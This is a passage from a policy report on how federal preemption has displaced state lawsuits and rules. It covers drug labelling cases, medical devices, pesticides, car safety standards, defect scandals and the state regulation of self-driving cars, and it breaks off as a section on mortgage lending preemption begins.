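In December 2000 the FDA proposed a rule on the format of drug labels and said it would not preempt state law. The preamble to the final rule, issued in 2006, said the opposite. It claimed that FDA approval set both a floor and a ceiling, and that suits over missing warnings threatened the agency's role as the expert regulator. The states had no chance to comment. A congressional staff report later found that the FDA's lawyers had ignored warnings from the agency's own scientists and career officials, who thought the preamble overstated how well the approval process kept labels accurate.

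The Supreme Court considered the preamble in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic in April 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, by IV push, which means injecting it directly into a vein. The drug entered an artery instead, where it causes gangrene, and doctors amputated Levine's hand and then her forearm. Clinics can almost eliminate this risk by giving the drug through an intravenous drip, which will not flow properly unless the tube is in a vein.

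Phenergan's label warned about gangrene from injection into an artery, but the jury decided that it did not warn adequately about IV push. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for her settlement with the clinic. At least 20 similar amputations had occurred since the 1960s. The FDA had suggested new wording about arterial injection in 1987, and Wyeth submitted it in 1988. The agency did not respond until 1996, when it told Wyeth to keep the old text. The trial judge found that neither the FDA nor Wyeth had given more than "passing attention" to the choice between push and drip.

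The Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Wyeth argued that it could not have obeyed both state and federal law, but the "changes being effected" rule would have let it strengthen the warning at once. The majority would not find it impossible to obey both without "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change. Wyeth also argued that such suits obstructed Congress's purposes. The majority answered that Congress had known about the suits for 70 years and had never barred them for prescription drugs, although it had written a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976.

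The justices gave the preamble no weight because it reversed, without a reasoned explanation, the FDA's longstanding position that its labelling standards were a minimum on which states could build. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the agency could still define by formal regulation when a label is a ceiling. It would first have to give the public notice and a chance to comment, which it had not done in 2006.

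### Brand-name or generic

A 1984 law, the Hatch-Waxman Amendments, made generic drugs much cheaper to bring to market. The maker of a generic must show that its product is equivalent to the brand-name drug and carries the same label, but it does not have to repeat the original clinical trials. The FDA interprets the same-label requirement as a continuing duty, so a generic company may not strengthen a warning unless the brand-name label changes too.

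This duty determined the outcome of *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Doctors prescribed Reglan, a drug for digestive problems, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, whose pharmacists dispensed the generic version, metoclopramide. After several years both women developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies have found the disorder in up to 29% of patients who take the drug for several years. The label already mentioned it, but the FDA did not order a boxed warning, its strongest kind, until 2009.

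The Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal law barred both suits. State law required a stronger label, but federal law forbade the generic companies to change it, so they could not obey both. The women argued that the companies could have asked the FDA to change the brand-name label. The majority found this insufficient because a company must be able to do what state law requires without the agency's permission.

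Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that the distinction "makes little sense" from the patients' point of view. They could have sued if their pharmacists had given them Reglan itself. Patients often have little say in which version they get, because every state allows pharmacists to substitute generics and some states require it in certain circumstances. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, noted that generics made up 75% of prescriptions in 2009, compared with 19% of drugs sold in 1984. Their share is now about 90%, so the ruling covers most of the medicines Americans take.

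The Court blocked another type of injury lawsuit in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013). Karen Bartlett took a generic painkiller, sulindac, for a sore shoulder and developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that destroys the skin. It left her disfigured and nearly blind. Faegre Drinker (2013) notes that the label listed the condition as a possible side effect but did not specifically warn of it, and that the FDA recommended such a warning for all similar painkillers only after she fell ill.

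Because *Mensing* ruled out a claim about the label, Bartlett argued that the drug itself was unreasonably dangerous, and a jury awarded her $21 million. The Supreme Court reversed the award, again by five to four. SCOTUSblog's *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* explains that Mutual could have avoided liability only by changing the drug or its label, and federal law prohibited both. The lower court had reasoned that Mutual could have stopped selling sulindac. The justices rejected that argument because a company can escape almost any conflict between state and federal law by leaving the market.

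### When the FDA has refused a warning

*Levine* left open what counts as "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a warning. The Court answered in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 patients claimed that Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, had weakened their thigh bones so much that they broke with little or no force. Merck had asked the FDA to approve a warning about "stress fractures" in 2008, and the agency refused in 2009. Merck argued that this refusal was clear evidence. The patients replied that a stress fracture is a different and usually milder injury, so the FDA had objected only to Merck's misleading description of the problem.

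The Court sent the case back with a stricter test. A company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. The test encourages candor because a company that withholds what it knows from the FDA cannot rely on the agency's refusal.

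### Medical devices and pesticides

Congress treated medical devices differently. The 1976 clause forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court applied it to lawsuits in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. The Court ruled 8–1 that the FDA's approval of the catheter's design and label set federal requirements that a jury could not add to.

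This protection covers only devices that have been through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which took the agency about 1,200 hours per device. Most devices reach the market through a much quicker process because they resemble an existing product, and in 1996 the Court had allowed injury suits over those to proceed. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the quicker process and gave premarket approval to 32. The device rules therefore give companies immunity roughly in proportion to the scrutiny their products have had. The drug rules don't follow this pattern, because people can sue brand-name makers, which run the clinical trials, but not generic makers.

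*Riegel* was the main precedent for the Roundup ruling, *Monsanto v. Durnell*. The majority found the pesticide and device preemption clauses nearly identical and concluded that the EPA's approval of a label must have the same effect as the FDA's approval of a device.

States can still ban a pesticide outright. Anyone can also petition the EPA to change a label and challenge a refusal in court. Durnell's lawyer argued that the EPA deserved less trust than the FDA. According to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026), he told the justices that the FDA receives far more rigorous data before approval and changes labels more often.

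The law firm Dechert reads *Durnell* as reaching other products with similar preemption clauses, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. Its effect on injury suits over those drugs and cosmetics should be small because, as the Court pointed out in *Levine*, Congress expressly preserved product liability suits when it preempted state rules on them in 1997.

| Product | Can an injured person sue over a missing warning? | Why |
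|---|---|---|
| Brand-name prescription drug | Yes, unless the FDA refused the warning with full information | The company can strengthen the label itself |
| Generic prescription drug | Generally no | The label must match the brand-name one |
| Over-the-counter drug | Yes | Congress preserved these suits in 1997 |
| Device with premarket approval | Only if the company broke a federal requirement | Congress barred additional state requirements |
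| Pesticide | No, if the EPA approved the label without the warning | Congress barred additional labelling requirements |

### Did lawsuits work as a check?

In *Levine* the majority described lawsuits as a second layer of protection, because the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and companies knew far more about their own products. It said suits could uncover hidden dangers and give companies a reason to disclose them promptly. Phenergan's history fits this description. In September 2009, six months after the ruling, the FDA required a boxed warning about gangrene on the injectable drug. Decades of amputation reports had not produced such a warning, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuit did.

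Vioxx is the best-known case, but it supports a narrower claim than people often make for it. Merck began selling the painkiller in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found about four times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older drug, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA negotiated with Merck for more than a year before the label described the finding, in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another of its trials showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

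Most of the lawsuits came after Merck withdrew Vioxx, so they did not take it off the market. They did lead to a $4.85 billion settlement in 2007 and force Merck to hand over internal documents. In 2008 researchers who had consulted for the plaintiffs used the documents to report that Merck employees had drafted articles for academics to sign, and that the company had played down deaths in its trials of Vioxx for Alzheimer's disease. Congress gave the FDA its power to order label changes in 2007, largely in response to Vioxx.

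In *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (JAMA, 2007), the physicians Aaron Kesselheim and Jerry Avorn examined lawsuits over Vioxx and several other drugs. They concluded that litigation had brought out new data on side effects, prompted researchers to reassess the risks, and changed how companies and regulators behaved. Because they chose prominent cases, their article cannot show how often lawsuits have these effects or how often they raise false alarms.

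Lawsuits by state attorneys general have also brought evidence to light. In 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for hiding unfavourable trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children. The company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen used those summaries to report that another GlaxoSmithKline drug, Avandia, was associated with a 43% higher risk of heart attack. His result may have been wrong. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010 but lifted the restrictions in 2013, after a review of a large trial did not confirm the danger.

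The lawsuits over Roundup had a similar effect. Courts unsealed internal Monsanto emails in 2017, including one in which an executive reported that an EPA official had said the official should "get a medal" for stopping another federal agency's review of glyphosate, the weedkiller's active ingredient. The other agency published its review anyway. The email does not show that the EPA was wrong about cancer, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union reached the same conclusion as the EPA. But private contacts like this rarely come to light, so lawsuits are one of the few ways to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. Preempting them makes capture harder to detect as well as harder to correct.

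The effect of *Mensing* on safety is difficult to measure. Brand-name and generic labels must match, so comparing them cannot show it. The federal government had told the Court that genuinely new information about older drugs "appears infrequently". In 2013 the consumer group Public Citizen counted 53 drugs that had received a boxed warning in about five years, after generic versions were already on sale. Such discoveries are therefore not rare, but the count does not show whether any warning came late because patients could not sue.

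The danger is probably greatest where the brand-name version has left the market, as Sotomayor said was the case for a third to a half of generic drugs. If no brand-name company is maintaining the label, a new warning depends on the FDA. The highest courts of California and Massachusetts let certain patients who took a generic sue the company that wrote the original label, but most courts have refused to allow such suits.

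### What juries do not see

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Levine*, argued that juries are badly placed to judge a drug's label because they see the patient it harmed but not the patients it helped, while the FDA has to weigh both. He also thought Levine's case was weak on its facts. The label said injection into a muscle was preferable and warned in capital letters about gangrene. The physician assistant gave too large a dose, in a part of the arm where arteries lie close to the surface, and continued after Levine complained of burning pain.

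Alito listed 20 injectable chemotherapy drugs, most of them far more dangerous than Phenergan if they leak into tissue. Only two of their labels prohibited IV push. He suggested that if juries applied their reasoning consistently, they could condemn the labels of many drugs that save lives.

The morning-sickness drug Bendectin is a real example of this concern. Its maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects, although the evidence did not support the claims. This left pregnant women in the United States without an approved drug for the condition for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

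Extra warnings can also do harm by hiding the important ones or frightening patients away from useful drugs. In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants could increase suicidal thinking in children. A 2014 BMJ study found that young people's use of the drugs then fell and that suicide attempts seemed to rise, although critics disputed how it measured attempts. Expert regulators can therefore misjudge the balance too.

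Juries have limited power over drug labels. The FDA can reject a warning that a company adds under pressure from lawsuits, and a company that has been open with the agency can then use the rejection as a defence. The jury in *Levine* did not require any particular wording. Neither Wyeth nor the government could name a case in which the FDA had acted against a company for strengthening a warning under the rule. This suggests that companies could safely have warned more, but also that the FDA had not been policing excessive warnings closely.

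### Was the FDA captured?

Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees to review their products. The fee for a new drug that needs clinical data is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and the current term runs until September 2027. Before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry.

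Companies pay the fees whether or not the FDA approves their drugs, so the fees have not simply bought approvals. Patients also wanted faster reviews, and AIDS activists had campaigned for them. Review times roughly halved in the decade after 1992. The industry's influence shows more clearly in the limits on how the FDA could spend the money. Until 2002 the FDA could not use the fees to monitor drugs after approval, which patients needed and companies had less reason to want. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, found the resources for that work "especially inadequate".

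The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the definition of capture given earlier, studied them with Evan Zucker and Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the two months before a deadline, and that those drugs were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a boxed warning. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a later study. The likely explanation is rushed work, which can happen without any official favouring a company. Carpenter was not neutral about lawsuits, having joined a brief on Levine's side.

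The 2006 preamble looks more like capture. It served the industry's interests, agency lawyers pushed it through over the objections of career staff, and the FDA skipped public comment. Daniel Troy, the FDA's chief counsel from 2001 to 2004, had begun intervening in private suits on the companies' side. He later filed a brief supporting Wyeth and became general counsel of GlaxoSmithKline. But claiming preemption was also White House policy. Other agencies under President George W. Bush made similar claims, and in 2009 President Obama told agencies to stop putting them in preambles without a sound legal basis. Government lawyer Edwin Kneedler argued for Wyeth under Bush in 2008 and for the injured patients in *Mensing* under Obama in 2011. In *Durnell* the government supported Monsanto.

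Party control explains less about the attempt to undo *Mensing*. In November 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic companies strengthen their own warnings, which would have allowed patients to sue them again. Public Citizen had petitioned for the change, and trial lawyers, who stood to gain from it, supported it. Generic companies said that different labels on the same drug would confuse doctors, and they commissioned a study that put the cost at $4 billion a year. The Obama administration repeatedly delayed the rule, and the FDA under President Trump withdrew it in December 2018, citing similar concerns.

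In this case the agency identified a safety problem, the industry organised against the solution, and the solution was dropped. That meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard. An official could still honestly have decided that cheap generics mattered more, since a drug does not help patients who cannot afford it. The evidence suggests weak capture, concentrated in monitoring after approval and in the rules on liability. The FDA's reviews still keep dangerous and ineffective drugs off the market.

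Justice Thomas wrote in *Durnell*, a pesticide case, that large established companies often have considerable influence over agency rules, and that the cost of registering a pesticide keeps smaller rivals out. This was essentially Stigler's argument. Thomas still joined the ruling that made the agency's decision final, because he thought the statute required it.

### Answers to the five questions

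1. **What federal law displaced.** It took away lawsuits over generic drugs, the most thoroughly reviewed devices and pesticide warnings, and left those over brand-name drugs. Congress chose this for devices and pesticides. For generics it was a side effect of a law meant to lower prices. Federal review replaced the suits as a source of safety standards, but nothing replaced them as a source of compensation.
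2. **Evidence of capture.** It is stronger than for the FCC, especially on the withdrawn generic-label rule, but shortages of money and changes of president account for much of the FDA's conduct.
3. **Who found the harm.** Usually it was company trials, doctors' reports and independent researchers. Plaintiffs' lawyers and attorneys general more often exposed what companies had known or withheld.
4. **What the remaining state powers achieved.** Injured patients won compensation, and New York's settlement opened a company's trial results to outsiders. Lawsuits also changed products directly. Monsanto's parent company, Bayer, replaced the glyphosate in Roundup for home gardeners to reduce its legal risk, while maintaining that the chemical was safe. Bendectin is the main example on the other side.
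5. **How it ended.** The divisions remain. Bills to overturn *Riegel* have failed in Congress, which has also left *Mensing* in place, and the FDA has abandoned its own attempt to fix the generic problem. A patient's right to sue over a prescription drug's warning still depends mainly on which version the pharmacist dispensed.

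## Car safety: federal standards, lawsuits and self-driving cars

Car manufacturers certify that their own models meet federal standards, and no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale the way the FDA approves a drug. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, tests a sample of models afterwards, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. It therefore usually learns that a car is dangerous only after the car has hurt people, sometimes through lawsuits.

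### The 1966 Safety Act

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused manufacturers of neglecting safety. Two of its clauses, now in the U.S. Code section titled *Relationship to other laws*, define what is left to the states.

When a federal safety standard is in effect, the preemption clause allows a state to have its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if the two are identical. The state may enforce that identical standard, and it may set higher standards for vehicles it buys for its own use. The Act has no provision like the one that lets California set its own vehicle emission limits.

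Under the savings clause, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law that most injury suits are based on. A jury may therefore decide that a manufacturer should have fitted a stronger seat belt than NHTSA requires, even though a state legislature may not require one.

The preemption clause applies only where a federal standard is in effect. In 1995 the Supreme Court allowed suits over trucks without antilock brakes because a lower court had suspended the federal standard that would have covered them. This limit is why states have had so much freedom to regulate self-driving cars.

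### Airbags and seat belts

In 1992 Alexis Geier hit a tree in her 1987 Honda Accord and was seriously injured. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for not installing one. A federal standard issued in 1984 required manufacturers to equip 10% of their 1987 cars with "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. Manufacturers could choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices.

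The Supreme Court ruled against Geier in 2000 by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion held that the preemption clause does not cover injury suits, because otherwise the savings clause would have no suits to save. But the savings clause does not protect a suit that conflicts with a federal standard, and the majority found that this one did. The department had wanted a mix of devices on the road, and a duty to put an airbag in every car would have defeated that plan. An earlier device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up had caused such anger that Congress barred the department from relying on it, and officials feared the same reaction to compulsory airbags. The dissenters, like Geier, read the standard as a minimum.

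The department had good reason for caution. By 2000 NHTSA had counted more than 150 people killed by airbags, most of them children. Congress had nevertheless required airbags in cars from the 1998 model year.

Several lower courts took the ruling to mean that any choice in a federal standard barred suits over the option a manufacturer had picked. The U.S. Supreme Court corrected them in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision in 2002 while wearing a lap-only belt in a rear aisle seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. Two members of her family, who had lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. A 1989 version of the same standard let manufacturers install either kind of belt in that seat. Illinois, 22 other states and the District of Columbia supported the family, and the Court ruled for the family without dissent, with Breyer again writing the opinion.

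Both standards gave manufacturers a choice that the lawsuits would have taken away. The cases differed in why the department had offered it.

| | Airbags, 1984 rule | Belts in rear inner seats, 1989 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials fear a public backlash? | Yes | No |
| Did they worry that the device could cause injuries? | Yes, especially to children | No |
| Did they want a mix of devices? | Yes | No |
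| Main reason for leaving a choice | A mix would build public confidence and lead to better devices | Lap-and-shoulder belts in those seats cost too much for the benefit |
| The government's view of the lawsuit | It conflicted with the rule | It did not |

The justices refused to treat the agency's judgement about cost as a reason to bar suits. Most safety standards involve such a judgement, so barring suits on that ground would turn those standards into ceilings and leave the savings clause with little effect. Justice Sonia Sotomayor stated the test most clearly in a separate opinion, writing that a standard that gives manufacturers a choice preempts lawsuits only if the agency's safety goal depends on their remaining free to choose.

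Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the test had no basis in law. He thought the savings clause settled the matter and accused the majority of "psychoanalysis" of regulators. The criticism has some force, because two people hurt in cars that complied with the same numbered standard got opposite rulings, depending on what officials had written years earlier. Under the test, an agency can also shield manufacturers from lawsuits by explaining, when it makes a rule, that safety requires giving them a choice.

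### The roof-strength rule

NHTSA had tried this before the Court decided *Williamson*. Its 1971 roof standard required a car's roof to bear 1.5 times the vehicle's weight. Public Citizen's *NHTSA's Proposed Roof Crush Rule Grossly Inadequate* recounts that the agency had first planned to test both sides of the roof, and that General Motors (GM) argued this was unnecessary. Years later, a lawsuit revealed that GM had tried the two-sided test on six of its own models and only one had passed.

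In August 2005 NHTSA (2005) proposed raising the roof-strength requirement to 2.5 times the vehicle's weight and extending it to larger pickups and sport utility vehicles. About 68% of new vehicles already met the new level. The agency expected the change to save 13 to 44 lives a year, at an average cost of about $11 for each vehicle that needed a stronger roof.

Near the end of the notice, NHTSA wrote that the rule would "preempt all conflicting State common law requirements, including rules of tort law". Its argument followed *Geier* closely. NHTSA said the proposal struck a "careful balance", because a heavier roof raises a vehicle's centre of gravity and can make it more likely to roll over. Spending money on roofs might also delay electronic stability control, which helps to prevent rollovers. On the previous page, NHTSA had concluded that it did not need to consult the states because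 the proposal would not substantially affect them.

This was the agency's second preemption claim in two months, after one in a June proposal on seating positions (Safety Research & Strategies, 2005). Members of both parties objected. Nineteen Democratic and seven Republican attorneys general signed a letter of protest (Claims Journal, 2005). In it they supported stronger roofs and acknowledged NHTSA's expertise, but named preemption as their main concern. Specter and Leahy (2005), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Judiciary Committee, also wrote to the agency about preemption. In 2008 NHTSA's deputy administrator told senators that the preemption language had been a trial balloon, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Senate Holds Hearing on Roof Strength; NHTSA Grilled on Pre-emption*.

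NHTSA dropped the claim in its 2009 final rule. Vehicle manufacturers had strongly supported the claim, but the agency wrote that it had reconsidered and did not foresee any conflict between the rule and state injury suits. The rule also doubled the force that the roofs of lighter vehicles must withstand, to three times the vehicle's weight, and required tests on both sides of the roof. The agency now expected the rule to prevent 135 deaths a year.

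If the 2005 version had become law with its preemption claim, juries could not have required more than a level that NHTSA abandoned as too low four years later. The 2005 figure was not necessarily a favour to the industry. The stronger rule cost between $875 million and $1.4 billion a year, and the agency's central estimate of its net effect ranged from a gain of $6 million to a loss of $458 million, so an honest official could have chosen a weaker one. The preemption claim is harder to defend, but it was also the policy of the Bush administration, which made the same claim for drug labels, and NHTSA dropped its claim for roofs after the White House changed hands. The Trump administration has not revived it. PolicyRisk's *Federal Regulators Propose Stronger Roof-Crush Tests for Future Vehicles* reports that in a 2025 proposal to delete the superseded standard, NHTSA said it did not intend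 to preempt injury suits.

### Firestone tires and the Ford Explorer

In the 1990s the treads of some Firestone tires began to peel off at speed, mostly in hot states. Many were on the Ford Explorer, a tall vehicle that could roll over when a rear tire failed. According to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, rollovers of Explorers with these tires caused more than 200 deaths and 700 injuries. NHTSA's final count of deaths linked to the tires was 271.

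In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, told NHTSA about 21 tread failures on Firestone tires, but the agency did not open an investigation. In 1999 Ford began replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia and other countries without informing NHTSA, which the law did not then require it to do. In February 2000 the Houston television station KHOU, following up a lawyer's tip, made the problem public with a report on the crashes. Many complaints followed, the agency opened an investigation in May, and Firestone recalled 6.5 million tires in August.

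The lawsuits helped expose the defect but also helped hide it. The New York Times reported in 2001 that several plaintiffs' lawyers had noticed the pattern in 1996 and kept it from NHTSA, because they feared that a weak investigation would clear the tires and ruin their cases. Firestone had also settled suits on terms that kept its documents secret. The lawyers' duty was to their clients, and they had no obligation to warn other drivers.

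Congress responded within months. The TREAD Act of November 2000 requires manufacturers to send NHTSA regular reports of claims over deaths and injuries, and to tell it about recalls abroad. NHTSA can therefore learn from lawsuits even when the parties settle in private, provided its staff read the reports.

### The GM ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars could slip out of the "run" position if a heavy key ring or a driver's knee pulled on it, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. Some GM engineers knew by 2005 that the switch turned too easily, but the company rejected a repair as too slow and expensive. In 2006 it quietly strengthened the part without changing the part number, which made the defect much harder for outsiders to trace.

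Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt lost power and another car struck it. Her parents sued. Their lawyer's engineer compared the ignition switch from her car with a new replacement and found that they differed inside, which exposed the change GM had concealed. During sworn testimony in April 2013, the lawyer confronted the GM engineer responsible with the two parts. GM settled that September and began its recall in February 2014. The lawyer then wrote to NHTSA that the recall left out affected models, and GM soon widened it, eventually to about 2.6 million cars. GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths, but the fund it set up to compensate victims accepted claims for 124.

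NHTSA had most of the information years earlier. After a crash in Wisconsin killed two teenagers in October 2006, a state trooper reported that the ignition had slipped and that this was probably why the airbags had not inflated. NHTSA received the report in 2007. That year the head of its screening team proposed investigating airbag failures in these cars, but a panel of officials rejected the idea. Officials looked again in 2010 and again took no action. They did not know that the airbags would not work with the ignition off.

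The attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia obtained $120 million from GM only in 2017. By then NHTSA had fined the company $35 million, the most the law allowed, and GM had agreed to pay $900 million to end a federal criminal case.

### Captured or short-staffed?

The Transportation Department's inspector general examined NHTSA's defects office in June 2015. One employee did the first screening of every consumer complaint, several hundred each working day, and set about nine in ten aside. Staff who interpreted statistical tests told the auditors they had no training in statistics. The office had overlooked the trooper's finding and related material that GM had submitted, and it rarely checked whether manufacturers' data were complete.

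These findings point more to a lack of capacity than to favouritism, but money was not the only problem. With better training and procedures, staff would have caught the trooper's report at little cost. Congress took a similar view in December 2015, when it made extra funds for the defects office conditional on carrying out the inspector general's recommendations. In 2023 the inspector general found that investigations still routinely missed the agency's own deadlines.

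There is some evidence for capture. In the dispute over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, two former NHTSA employees who had moved to Toyota negotiated with their old colleagues over the scope of the agency's inquiries. David Strickland, who ran NHTSA until January 2014, later spoke for a coalition of companies, including Google, Ford and Uber, that wanted national rules for self-driving cars. But Carpenter and Moss require evidence that the industry's efforts shifted policy. In the two deadliest cases, the manufacturers got their way by withholding information from the regulator, which does not require capturing it. The Toyota negotiations come closer to their definition and can fairly be described as weak capture.

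An engineer working for a plaintiff found the ignition switch defect. A trained engineer reading the files might have found it too, but tougher rules on former officials would not have exposed it.

### Self-driving cars

NHTSA's standards cover brakes, lights, seat belts and other equipment, but none tests how well software drives. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report crashes. The states license drivers and write traffic laws, and with no federal driving standard in effect, they have also decided who may put a driverless car on the road.

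Since 2014, California has required a permit to test self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the cars, and a separate commission licenses paid rides. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a GM subsidiary, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the city's objections.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it video ending at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and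 had not mentioned the dragging. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the misleading account. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country.

The week before California acted, NHTSA had opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November. But NHTSA took almost a year to penalize Cruise, with a $1.5 million fine for incomplete crash reports. California could act in 22 days because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate, and NHTSA has no power to require such permission for any car.

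Other states have been weaker checks on self-driving cars. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit. When the DMV revoked their registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days later, but federal crash investigators concluded that the state's weak oversight had contributed to her death. Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars in 2017, and did not pass a law requiring state authorisation for driverless ones until 2025.

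Trucks are now going through the same process. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing into service. In May 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that a federal trucking law does not block claims that a company was negligent in choosing a carrier, because Congress had preserved the states' authority over motor vehicle safety.

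### The case for one national standard

Manufacturers argue that cars cross state lines and their software cannot sensibly change at each border. They already build to one set of federal equipment standards and want the same for automated driving. Delay may also lead to more deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had been in about 80% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers over comparable distances. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that the biggest obstacle to safer cars is an industry that earns its money from car accidents. This is an opinion column, but it resembles Stigler's point about the railroads and truck weights, that interest groups can use state law too.

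The argument for uniform rules is strongest for how a car is built and how its software performs, and weaker for permits. California's suspension of Cruise required no change to any vehicle's design, and Waymo has expanded into several states with different rules.

In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles while leaving them registration, licensing, insurance and traffic law. It preserved injury suits. A companion bill stalled in the Senate, where several Democrats objected that it would displace state rules before federal ones existed. A House subcommittee took up a successor early in 2026. That bill would also limit state rules, and would let NHTSA exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year per manufacturer from existing standards. The current limit is 2,500.

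Industry groups were still pressing Congress for uniform rules that summer. In August the American Trucking Associations endorsed the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, which is meant to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across the states (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

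NHTSA may not need a new statute to displace some state rules. In June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A month later Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was also working on requirements for how such cars behave on the road. Once such a standard takes effect, the 1966 preemption clause will apply to it automatically. Manufacturers could then argue that the clause bars any different state rule on the same aspect of a car's performance. States would answer that they were regulating driving, as they always have. Courts have not had to decide where vehicle performance ends and driving begins, because until now the driver was not part of the vehicle.

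Injury suits would probably survive such a standard under *Williamson* if NHTSA wrote it as a minimum. If the agency explained that safety depended on letting companies choose among approaches, the companies would have a preemption defence under *Geier*.

### Answers to the five questions

1. **What federal law displaced.** It displaced state equipment standards wherever a federal one was in effect, and put a working set of federal standards in their place. Injury suits mostly survived. States still license self-driving cars, because there is no federal driving standard to displace their rules.
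2. **Evidence of capture.** It is modest. The defects office was poorly trained and thinly staffed, and manufacturers hid what they knew. The 2005 preemption claim pleased the industry but followed White House policy.
3. **Who found the harm.** An insurer's researcher, lawyers and a television station found the tire failures before NHTSA acted. A state trooper and then a plaintiff's engineer traced the ignition defect. In the Cruise case the state and federal agencies each held part of the picture.
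4. **What the remaining state powers achieved.** Lawsuits led to the GM recall and to a large part of what the public knows about both defects, though secrecy in earlier suits delayed the Firestone recall. California's permit system stopped Cruise within weeks. Arizona's lack of one left Uber unsupervised.
5. **How it ended.** NHTSA withdrew its claim against lawsuits in 2009, and the Supreme Court narrowed *Geier* two years later. Congress repaired the agency's sources of information after Firestone and paid for more investigators after GM, in both cases once the deaths were public. Who will regulate automated driving remains open.

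## Mortgage lending: the 2004 preemption of state laws for national banks

NHTSA dropped its claim that a federal standard could override injury suits. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, claimed broader power to override state law, and it kept to that position. Its rules exempted national banks from state mortgage lending laws that still applied to their competitors, so economists could compare the two groups' loans before and after the change. These comparisons are the best available measurements of preemption's effects.

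An American bank can choose to get its charter, the licence to operate as a bank, from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department. Many mortgages also came from independent mortgage companies, which had no bank charter and answered mainly to the states.

### State laws against predatory lending

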